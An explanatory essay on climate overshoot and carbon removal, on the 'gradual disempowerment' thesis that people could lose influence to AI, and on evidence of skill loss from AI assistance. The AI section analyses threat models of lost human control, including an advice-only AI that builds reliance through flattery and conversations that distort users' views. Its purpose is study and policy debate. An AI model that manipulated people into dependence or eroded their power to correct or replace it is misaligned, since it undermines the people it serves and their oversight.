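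Hysteresis in the temperature itself is a further complication, because the deep ocean draws less heat from the surface the warmer it gets. Suppose that the planet loses 1.3 watts per square metre to space for each degree of surface warming, and that the deep ocean takes 0.7 watts for each degree by which the surface has warmed more than the deep. When these losses balance the heating from greenhouse gases,

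surface warming = (heating + 0.7 × deep-ocean warming) ÷ 2

Suppose that heating reaches 2.6 watts per square metre on the way up, when the deep ocean has warmed by 0.4°C and the surface is 1.44°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Decades later, people have removed enough carbon dioxide to bring the heating back to 2.6 watts per square metre, but the deep ocean has by then warmed by 0.9°C. The surface is now about 1.62°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, almost 0.2°C more than it was with the same atmospheric composition on the way up.

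This gap largely disappears when one compares temperature with total emissions. At the same total, the air contains less carbon dioxide when the total is falling than when it was rising, because forests and the ocean have had longer to absorb it. This offsets the effect of the warmer deep ocean, so the figure of 220 billion tonnes per tenth of a degree can be roughly right for both warming and cooling.

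The ocean responds far more slowly than the air. Momme Butenschön, an ocean modeller at the CMCC research centre in Italy, presented model runs to 2100 in which people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. After the planet's surface began to cool, the upper ocean stayed at the same temperature for at least 30 to 40 years. Between 200 and 1,000 metres down, the water kept warming for some years and then levelled off. Deeper still, it continued to warm, acidify and lose oxygen as before. The runs end before the deep water shows any recovery, so his group has asked for more time to extend them to 2300.

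Forests and seas have absorbed half of people's emissions so far, but AFP's Macnamara reports a record jump in atmospheric carbon dioxide and concern at the World Meteorological Organization that these natural sinks are weakening. If they are, the same emissions will warm the planet more than they used to, and people will have more carbon dioxide to remove after net zero to bring temperatures back down.

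### A second line above 1.5°C

Carbon dioxide removal "can only contribute credibly" to getting back below 1.5°C this century if warming peaks well below 2°C, according to a September UNEP report quoted in Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026). Even if removal grows at an optimistic pace, UNEP doubts that it will lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree by 2100. Reisinger and colleagues expect governments to end up arguing about a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C, because a lower one no longer looks feasible and a higher one would put a return this century out of reach.

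So a new line has appeared as the world approaches the old one. Governments chose 1.5°C by deciding how much risk to accept. The new line depends on how much carbon dioxide people can remove and how long they are willing to take:

highest recoverable peak (°C) = 1.5 + 0.45 × (net removal per year × years) ÷ 1,000, with removal in billions of tonnes

Removing a net 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for fifty years would bring warming back to 1.5°C from a peak of 1.73°C. At 5 billion tonnes a year, the peak could be no higher than 1.61°C. If people accepted a return by 2200, 150 years of removal at 10 billion tonnes a year would bring warming back from almost 2.2°C. The "well below 2°C" limit is therefore a judgement about how much removal is technically feasible, how much people will pay for it and how long they will wait, with 2100 as the deadline. As far as anyone knows, the climate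 doesn't change suddenly at that limit. But a later deadline increases the physical risks, since ice sheets that can survive decades above their critical temperature may not survive two centuries.

Climate Action Tracker gave the idea a more dramatic name in its press release of 12 November 2026, *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to "irrecoverable overshoot"*. The warning rests on its projections for 2100, which are 2.7°C of warming under present policies, 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, and 1.9°C if they also keep every long-term promise, as Beament reports.

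Neither the headline nor Beament's article defines "irrecoverable", but calculating how much carbon dioxide would have to be removed gives the word a fairly clear meaning. Returning from 2.7°C would take about 2,640 billion tonnes of net removal, or 264 years at 10 billion tonnes a year, and the ratio between emissions and warming is unreliable over so large a reversal. Returning from 1.9°C would take 880 billion tonnes and 88 years, which is too slow to finish by 2100 but hardly irrecoverable. The group's projections therefore fall on both sides of any sensible boundary, and the outcome depends on promises that governments have so far failed to keep.

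The group calculates that to keep the overshoot as small as possible, emissions must fall by about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year from 2035 to 2050. These cuts would leave emissions in 2050 at about a seventh of today's level. Fossil fuel emissions fell by 7% in 2020, when governments closed much of the world economy because of Covid-19. From 2035, emissions would have to fall faster than that every year for fifteen years. But Niklas Höhne, whose institute helps to run Climate Action Tracker, sees signs that emissions are about to peak and could then decline faster than he had expected.

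The new threshold is not sharp either. If net removal runs at 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, each further tenth of a degree of warming delays the return by 22 years, and at some point the return is so distant that no government will plan for it. Governments seem unlikely to agree formally on where that point lies. China, India and Saudi Arabia appear to prefer "well below 2°C" as the main goal, and Reisinger and colleagues suspect that the UN climate talks may never settle on an exact peak.

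The one faster way to cool the planet is to reflect some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles high in the atmosphere. This leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so the warming would come back if people stopped. SRM360, a website about this technique, describes its omission from UNEP's overshoot report as notable.

### Whether the prospect of removal excuses delay

James Dyke's charge that future removal lets people "burn now, pay later" has gained support since UNEP adopted the language of return. CIEL, a group of environmental lawyers, accuses governments in *'Managing’ Overshoot is Not a Strategy* (2026) of gambling on removal when they have a legal duty to phase out fossil fuels. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), published the same day as UNEP's September report, similarly objects that the report barely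 mentions a fossil fuel phase-out. Richard Betts, one of the UNEP report's authors, evidently shares some of this worry, since he says removal is no "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Common Dreams.

The strongest form of the objection is that one generation promises the removal and another has to carry it out. A government that emits a tonne today and counts on removal, instead of cutting that tonne now, relies on people in 2070 to pay for a method that may not work at scale. If governments emit an extra 100 billion tonnes on the promise of later removal, with a 60% chance of full removal and a 40% chance of no removal at all, the expected amount left in the air is 40 billion tonnes. Even if all of it is eventually removed, the planet will have been warmer for decades in the meantime.

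Lamb and colleagues quantified the effect of delay by comparing the most ambitious scenarios with others in which governments wait ten years before making steep cuts and still aim for 1.5°C.

| Median scenario, 2023–2100 | Steep cuts now | Steep cuts ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Total removal (billion tonnes) | 841 | 1,005 |
| Conventional methods (billion tonnes) | 405 | 398 |
| Novel methods (billion tonnes) | 380 | 577 |
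| Years above 1.5°C | 55 | 68 |

With a delay, conventional removal does not increase, because no more land is available for it. Novel methods, which have the shortest track record, would have to provide all the additional removal, which means removing 50% more carbon dioxide than they would without the delay.

Supporters of removal reply that cutting back on it now would make the gamble worse. Carbon180, an American group that campaigns for carbon removal, wants governments to cut emissions as fast as possible while building removal, and to drop methods that fail to scale. It quotes UNEP's view that decisions in the coming decade will determine whether countries keep the ability to go beyond net zero. This is plausible given the doublings required. An industry that starts ten years late and grows at the same speed reaches every later stage ten years late, and a government that discovers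 in 2050 that the climate is unusually sensitive cannot expand removal to 10 billion tonnes by the following year.

Schleussner and colleagues want a large removal capacity as a hedge against high warming, but they doubt that people can build it at that scale, so they treat rapid emission cuts as the only dependable way to reduce the risk. These positions are consistent as long as the capacity is held in reserve. The 841 billion tonnes of removal in the ambitious scenarios are already committed to offsetting remaining emissions and to addressing the warming expected from an average climate response. A hedge against stronger warming would need removal capacity beyond that amount.

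The critics are right about removal that governments plan in place of emissions cuts, but Carbon180 is right about removal they build in addition. Setting separate targets for emissions and removal is one practical way to tell the two apart. Most national pledges instead set a single net target, which lets a government count a promised forest the same way as a closed coal plant. The EU is the only party with a binding, quantified removal target in law, and that target covers only land, requiring net removals of 310 million tonnes a year by 2030.

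### Who would pay

At 100 dollars a tonne, the bottom of the IPCC's range for direct air capture, removing 660 billion tonnes would cost 66 trillion dollars. Spread over 66 years, that is a trillion dollars a year, a little under 1% of the world's present output. At 300 dollars a tonne, it would cost three times as much. Rich countries could afford their shares, but they have not yet agreed on what those shares are.

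Carbon prices now raise money for governments, but under net removal governments would spend more than they collect. Suppose the remaining emitters release 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and pay 100 dollars a tonne, which raises 400 billion dollars. To achieve a net removal of 10 billion tonnes, governments must buy 14 billion tonnes of removal, which costs 1,400 billion dollars at the same price. The shortfall is a trillion dollars, and it always equals the price times the net removal. The rule that polluters pay cannot cover the shortfall, because the pollution is in the past and many of the polluters are dead or bankrupt. Reisinger and colleagues see no convincing account yet of how a country that goes first would gain an economic advantage.

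Under the climate convention, countries share responsibility according to their means and their contribution to climate change. Reisinger and colleagues conclude that developed countries must go net-negative first, even if the world as a whole aims only for net zero, because poorer countries will take longer to reach net zero. They expect a similar dispute within the EU, where central and eastern members may ask Germany, France and Denmark to go well below zero on their behalf. In models, European power stations go net-negative early while farming continues to emit.

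In mid-2026 only Denmark had a net-negative target, according to Oliver Geden of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, whom Keating quotes. Denmark aims to cut its emissions by 110% from their 1990 level by 2050. The 10% beyond net zero amounts to roughly 8 million tonnes of net removal a year, so a global net removal of 10 billion tonnes a year would be more than a thousand times as large. The EU also foresees negative emissions after 2050 in its climate law, but has not set a figure.

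Voters would have to support these payments for longer than most of them will live. Livia Fritz of the University of Geneva and her colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in six countries about hypothetical projects for direct air capture, bioenergy with carbon capture, or rock weathering. In every country and for every method, support rose when local people shared in the benefits and when the operator did not run the project for profit. This is encouraging for a single plant, but it is little evidence about whether people would pay for thousands of them through their taxes.

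## The proposed danger line for gradual loss of human influence to AI

Warming does not take away people's ability to remove carbon dioxide, although fires and storm damage make removal harder. Losing influence to AI may be different, because people would need influence to regain it. Some researchers therefore fear a point of no return, but nobody has been able to locate it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this fear. It argues that people could end up with little say over how they live even if AI never suddenly becomes far more capable and every system does what its owner asks.

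### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, and also without trying, because the institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea spreads only if people repeat it. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because no society has ever been without it.

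In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People mostly spend what they earn, so firms make what people want to buy. If AI did most of the work, the money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would cater to whoever received it instead.

People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers would earn two-thirds more than before, but their share of the economy would be a sixth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

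A government has to treat its people tolerably as long as it depends on them for taxes and for soldiers and police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences for itself, even if it still held elections.

The spread of harmful ideas has also been limited because a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. AI systems can write and spread ideas without that limit. An early example is Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

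Firms and governments have reasons to hand work to AI even if they dislike the overall result. A firm that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than rivals that don't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear a neighbour that puts AI in charge.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence can spread between institutions through the same connections that might be expected to keep them in check, such as a government's regulation of a market. A company that grows rich by replacing workers with AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that would have restrained it.

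Repairs can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. That replaces the lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Because of this danger, *Position* (2026), which favours taxing the use of AI, argues that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to care what citizens need.

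The main evidence comes from rentier states, whose income comes largely from oil or other resources instead of their people's work. *Position* describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many citizens of the Gulf monarchies are comfortable but have little say in government, which fits relative disempowerment better than poverty would. Norway, a democracy that also earns a great deal from oil, doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its people, because it was a democracy before it found the oil and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax.

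### What the argument implies about a threshold

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they fear "effectively irreversible", but they don't give a level of influence at which it becomes so. They list the "key thresholds or tipping points" among the questions researchers still have to answer. They believe people can still intervene, so on their view the world has not yet reached the point of no return, but they know of no concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

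Their case for irreversibility rests on incentives. As people lose influence, those who gain from the loss become better able to resist its reversal. This makes a trap plausible, but it doesn't establish how hard it would be to escape or where it begins. Seventeen months later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeated the question about thresholds and added that, even for military AI alone, the field needs a framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

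### Lines that others have drawn since

Sahoo (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper. Past this threshold, institutions can no longer rebuild lost human capacity by normal means. Capacity here is their ability to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. In the main version of the model, it falls by up to 8% a year because AI makes the decisions, and by another 9% if nobody practises making them:

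capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if unused)

If institutions delegate everything, capacity falls by 17% a year, and about 6% remains after 15 years. Sahoo puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years in this version, and at 8 to 50 years under other assumptions about the two rates.

The model is weak evidence that such a threshold exists. Its equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so capacity can never rise and irreversibility is built into the model. The historical check is also flawed, because it puts American federal spending on prevention in 2007 at both 150 billion dollars and about 86% of all federal spending, which was well over two trillion dollars.

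Sahoo's verbal account is more useful. Rebuilding human expertise would have to compete for money with AI systems that already do the job, so people might be unwilling to pay for a return even if it were possible. The threshold therefore depends on how fast AI progresses and how much people delegate to it, much as "irrecoverable overshoot" depends on how much carbon removal people will fund.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a stricter test. They consider people permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic means of restoring it. One route is "accumulated delegation", in which many sensible handovers to AI together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. Delegation alone doesn't meet the test, because people may still be able to overrule or replace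 a system.

They also distinguish the influence people have now from the chance that they will keep or regain it. A country under emergency rule might score 0.2 out of 1 for influence and have a 90% chance of recovery. A prosperous country that runs on systems nobody can replace might score 0.6 and have a 30% chance of avoiding permanent loss. A danger line based on current influence would identify the first country as at risk but not the second, which is more likely to lose its influence permanently.

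Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the debate has never defined control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A city council that uses AI to run its buses, for example, must be able to change the service's aims, find out what the buses are doing, and step in with enough staff and money to make a difference. Its contractors' aims must also fit its own.

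Under this definition, there is no single line to cross. The council may lose control of the timetable but still decide whether the city has buses at all, and a decision that strengthens the council may weaken the passengers. People can also lose control without an AI system or anyone else gaining it, for example if the scheduling software fails and nobody can run the service by hand.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that societies could become so entangled with AI that removing it from essential services would risk collapse, as switching off the power grid would today. Such a society would be past Sahoo's threshold, since no institution would choose to risk collapse. It might not be past the line that Sienicki and Sienicki draw, because people who can't do without AI may still be able to decide what it is for, just as governments still regulate electricity companies even though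 nearly everyone depends on electricity.

### An index for one person and one adviser

The most exact measure so far covers a single relationship. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models a person and an AI system that can only give advice. Reliance is the share of decisions in which the person does what the adviser recommends. An adviser can increase it through flattery or by making itself convenient, and if it doesn't fade,

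new reliance = old reliance + growth rate × (1 − old reliance)

In Oberman's example, a person can do a hard task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0. Without advice, the person would always choose the hard task, but an adviser might recommend the easy one every time. With a growth rate of 10%, reliance on the adviser goes from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19, so the value the person can guarantee, whatever the adviser recommends, falls from 1 to 0.90 and then to 0.81.

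The disempowerment index has three terms:

index = value lost through changes already made to the person's situation + value the person can no longer guarantee − credit for help the adviser actually gives

Suppose reliance has reached 0.19, and earlier advice led the person to sell some tools, so the hard task is now worth only 0.70.

- The sale of the tools costs 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
- The person can guarantee only 0.81 × 0.70 = 0.567, which is 0.133 less than 0.70.
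- If the adviser always recommends the easy task, it earns no credit, and the index is 0.433. If it always recommends the hard task, it earns a credit of 0.133, and the index is 0.30.

If the person then stops listening to the adviser altogether, they regain the freedom to choose but not the tools lost through earlier choices, so the index is 0.30 in both cases.

The index can also be low despite a real loss of power. If the person had kept the tools and the adviser always gave good advice, the index would be zero, although the person could guarantee only 0.81. Oberman tracks the guarantee separately because a person who depends on a kind adviser could not resist if the adviser stopped being kind.

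He uses the model to compare safeguards. A safety check on the day the adviser is installed can miss the danger, because reliance grows afterwards. Two other safeguards can help, though neither restores the lost tools. A firm cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose. Regularly wiping the adviser's memory can remove its incentive to build reliance, if the sessions between wipes are short enough. In one example, an adviser rewarded for approval never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

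The model leaves out fading skills and changes in what the person wants. It also assumes that someone outside the relationship enforces the cap. For a whole society, the enforcers would be officials who may rely on AI themselves, and Oberman accepts that his guarantees do not cover that case.

### What people can measure now

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, the complexity of new laws, and AI's share of the economy, measured separately from the shares of labour and capital. Sahoo would count how often people challenge AI recommendations. Each indicator is ambiguous on its own. For example, people may challenge recommendations less often because they have given up or because the recommendations have improved.

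AI companies already publish figures on how decisions are divided between people and AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming assistant. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people were still setting the goals. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise, so experts would score as the most disempowered on an index that only counted delegated work. The study doesn't show whether these people could have finished the work without Claude.

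Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This measures ability, and a model can choose well without having the authority to choose. Shares of output can also mislead. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic adopted, yet the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports.

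Even an exact figure for the share of research that Claude leads would not show who can overrule Claude, who chose the aims, or whether the staff could continue without it. The figure would also cover only one AI company, where people have unusual reasons to delegate to AI and unusual skill in checking the results.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's view of reality, their value judgements or their actions. Douglas and Duvenaud also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which supports Oberman's assumption that an adviser can win approval by building reliance.

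Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that in another study, more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 500 because one is for severe distortion and the other is for delegation. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about delegation, most of which is harmless to the person doing it. Neither study can show whether a government has become less responsive because it needs fewer workers.

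### Whether a line keeps its meaning after people cross it

A line set at a level of influence can work much like the 1.5°C limit. Suppose a law requires human officials to decide at least 80% of appeals against refused benefits. A backlog builds up, AI takes over more cases, and the human share drops to 60% for three years before the government hires more staff. The country has overshot its limit by 20 percentage points. During those years, the government can still use the limit to measure how far it has to go back, and a share of 70% would still be better than 60%.

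Returning to the old number would not help people who wrongly lost their benefits in the meantime. It would also count as a recovery only if the number still measured influence, which it might not if the new officials merely signed whatever the software proposed.

A point of no return cannot guide a recovery in this way, so it is useful only as a warning beforehand. If people recover, they had not passed it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that people never will. They would want an explanation of why every realistic route back had closed.

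People will therefore rarely have good reason to give up. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a society has passed the point of no return, and that an attempt at recovery uses up 1 unit of value but produces 10 if the point still lies ahead. The expected gain is 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 units, and the attempt remains worthwhile until the chance of having passed the point reaches 90%.

Because nobody knows exactly where the danger line is, each transfer of influence to AI carries some risk of crossing it, just as each tenth of a degree of warming carries an expected loss when the location of a climate threshold is unknown. But transfers of influence, unlike warming, have no common unit. Letting AI choose whom a ministry prosecutes is far more dangerous than letting it filter the ministry's junk mail, though each is one transfer. The view that every increment matters still implies that small losses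 of influence matter, but ranking them requires a judgement about which powers people would need to regain lost influence.

People's powers to replace an AI system, change its aims and run a service without it probably matter most. A government could set minimum levels for these powers directly, for example by requiring every public service to show once a year that its staff can work for a week without AI. People could fall below such a minimum and recover, and having one would help keep them well short of the point of no return.

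### Losing the means of return

The argument that return is harder for influence than for temperature depends on how people recover influence. They pass laws, go on strike, move their money or persuade others, and all of these require some influence to begin with. A small model shows what could follow. Let influence run from 0 to 1, and suppose that competition takes away 0.03 each year. People win some back, and they win more when they have more influence to use and more lost ground to recover:

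influence regained per year = 0.2 × influence left × influence lost

| Influence left | Regained per year | Taken away per year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.03 | +0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.03 | +0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.03 | +0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.03 | −0.012 |

Influence settles at 0.82 if it starts above about 0.18 and falls to zero if it starts below that, so 0.18 is a tipping point. If competition takes away 0.04 a year instead, the tipping point rises to about 0.28, and if it takes away more than 0.05, influence declines from every starting level. A society whose influence has held steady at 0.25 can therefore end up below the tipping point because competition has begun to take away more each year.

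The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that people can recover only through the influence they still have. If outside help restored 0.03 a year no matter how little influence people had left, it would cancel the original pressure, and people could recover from any level above zero.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a similar trap for human capability, in which people become dependent on AI once its performance passes a critical level. In its model, capability near zero recovers at a negligible rate, and the paper treats this irreversibility as a mathematical result instead of an assumption. But the result follows from assuming that people relearn in proportion to what they can still do. Even at a negligible rate, capability can eventually recover. If it grows by 10% a year, it takes about seven years to rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and about 41 years to rise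 from 0.01 to 0.5, which a society could wait out if it had the time and faced no further pressure.

Workers without a vote eventually won one in many countries, which gives some hope that lost influence can be regained. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those workers still had leverage, because states needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Past recoveries are therefore weaker evidence about people whom institutions no longer need. The argument that people can lose the means to regain influence is sound, but it applies fully only after AI has replaced them in most of these roles.

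### Doubts about the thesis

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that people who are losing out will notice and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers later broke threshing machines, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over the use of AI. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He expects open conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has pushed aside, and thinks events could branch or reverse as a result.

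This is a good objection to the idea that humans would lose influence smoothly and without opposition. It is less effective against the fear of where that loss ends, because resistance can fail. Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state with AI surveillance and automated forces could stop unrest before it grew, though Jedlička thinks they treat this point too briefly. He also wants them to include social mechanisms such as lock-in, which makes early choices hard to undo, as with the width of Britain's railway tracks. Lock-in would make some losses of influence more permanent.

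Others expect politics to protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of legal company for AI agents, replies that humans will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Humans may well keep that power in law, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that votes will matter less while the law stays the same. A full reply would have to explain why a government that no longer needed its voters' work or taxes would still do what they asked.

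Some doubt that AI will change society so deeply. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI will take over existing jobs but leave the basic structure of the economy in place, with people taking part "if only as consumers". But consumers without wages need another source of income, and if that is the state, they are in the position Kulveit and colleagues warn about. The doubt is more convincing if AI leaves people a good deal of paid work.

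People are also unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. A country that kept human judges and tax inspectors could lend them to one that had not, and outside help of this kind removes the trap in the model. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which hold back will fall behind economically, so that the most powerful states will be those where people have little influence. Uneven loss makes recovery easier only if the countries that keep human influence are strong enough to survive.

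AI itself might help people regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with faster institutions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts a "Hollow Economy", which produces a lot under little human control, with one that uses AI to extend human thinking. Avoiding the Hollow Economy would require shared ways of checking AI's work and clear liability when AI fails.

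A residents' group could already use AI to find the clause in a 2,000-page planning bill that affects its street, and gain influence it never had. But it would then be in the same position as Oberman's person with the kind adviser. If the system became unreliable, the group would need another system, or members who could still read the bill themselves, to keep that influence.

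## Whether skills lost to AI assistance return

People can take work back from an AI system only if some of them can still do it. Skill is much easier to measure than influence. The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI assistance comes from Polish clinics that look for early signs of bowel cancer.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

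Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four clinics. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared the three months before installation with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation.

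| Period | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of its earlier level. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected over-reliance on AI (Fortune, 2025).

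The dates make it fair to compare AI days with other days after the installation, but they don't make the comparison with the months before fair. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. They examined 1,382 people in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

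Even with AI on, detection was lower than before the clinics had AI, though that difference could be chance. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill and the software made up for part of the loss. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about 20%, which would lift 22.4% to about 27%, not far from the 25.3% observed. But a heavier workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

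Adenoma detection rates can also fall where nobody uses AI. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, the rate rose by four points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

A longer Japanese study found no loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed a hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same.

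Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a less comforting conclusion from the same data, that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in equally large groups of patients. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small and that tumours averaging two centimetres are hard to miss with or without AI. They also think the studies of deskilling differ too much for a firm conclusion. The Polish result is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how much skill people lose when they use AI.

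### Tests taken after the AI is gone

Experiments avoid the problem of busy months because researchers decide at random who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those who practised alone, but then scored 17% worse on a test taken without it, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students who used a version that gave hints and withheld answers solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as those who practised alone.

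*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked beside a chatbot that already had the answer to each problem. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

Other researchers tested how well people learn something new. Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed them on it, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui had Brazilian students study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American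 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it.

| Experiment | Average score, AI group | Average score, others | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 57% | 74% | At once |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions again | 71% | 77% | At once |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 76% | 89% | At once |
| Anthropic, coding | 50% | 67% | After the task |
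| Barcaui, course material | 57.5% | 68.5% | After 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes, new subject | 63% | 56% | At once |

The evidence for some of these gaps is weaker than it looks. In the first fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but not those who had solved enough problems with the chatbot's help. They fixed this in the second experiment, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. Barcaui began with 120 students, but judging by his statistics, only about 85 took the final test.

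Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been allowed AI were still about five points ahead a week later, roughly three-quarters of their original lead. Students who asked the chatbot to explain things kept their gains in test scores. Those who had it write for them turned in better essays at first, but the improvement was gone when they wrote alone a week later.

Taking hints also did less harm than taking answers in the other experiments. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. This comparison is weaker than the one between Bastani's groups, because these people chose how to use the chatbot, whereas researchers assigned Bastani's groups.

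Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Participants in the AI groups had practised less, and in two of the three experiments they were also clearly more likely to skip a problem when working alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow. If so, the effect might wear off by the next morning, or it might build up over years of daily use. They can't tell which, because they tested people only once, straight after removing the chatbot.

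None of these studies follows people from losing a skill to recovering it. Barcaui waited longest, but a single test after 45 days cannot show whether the weaker students later caught up. The Polish researchers stopped after three months, with the software still in use. To observe recovery, they would have had to switch it off for good and keep counting adenomas. They call for trials in which doctors alternate between periods with and without AI, which could measure recovery.

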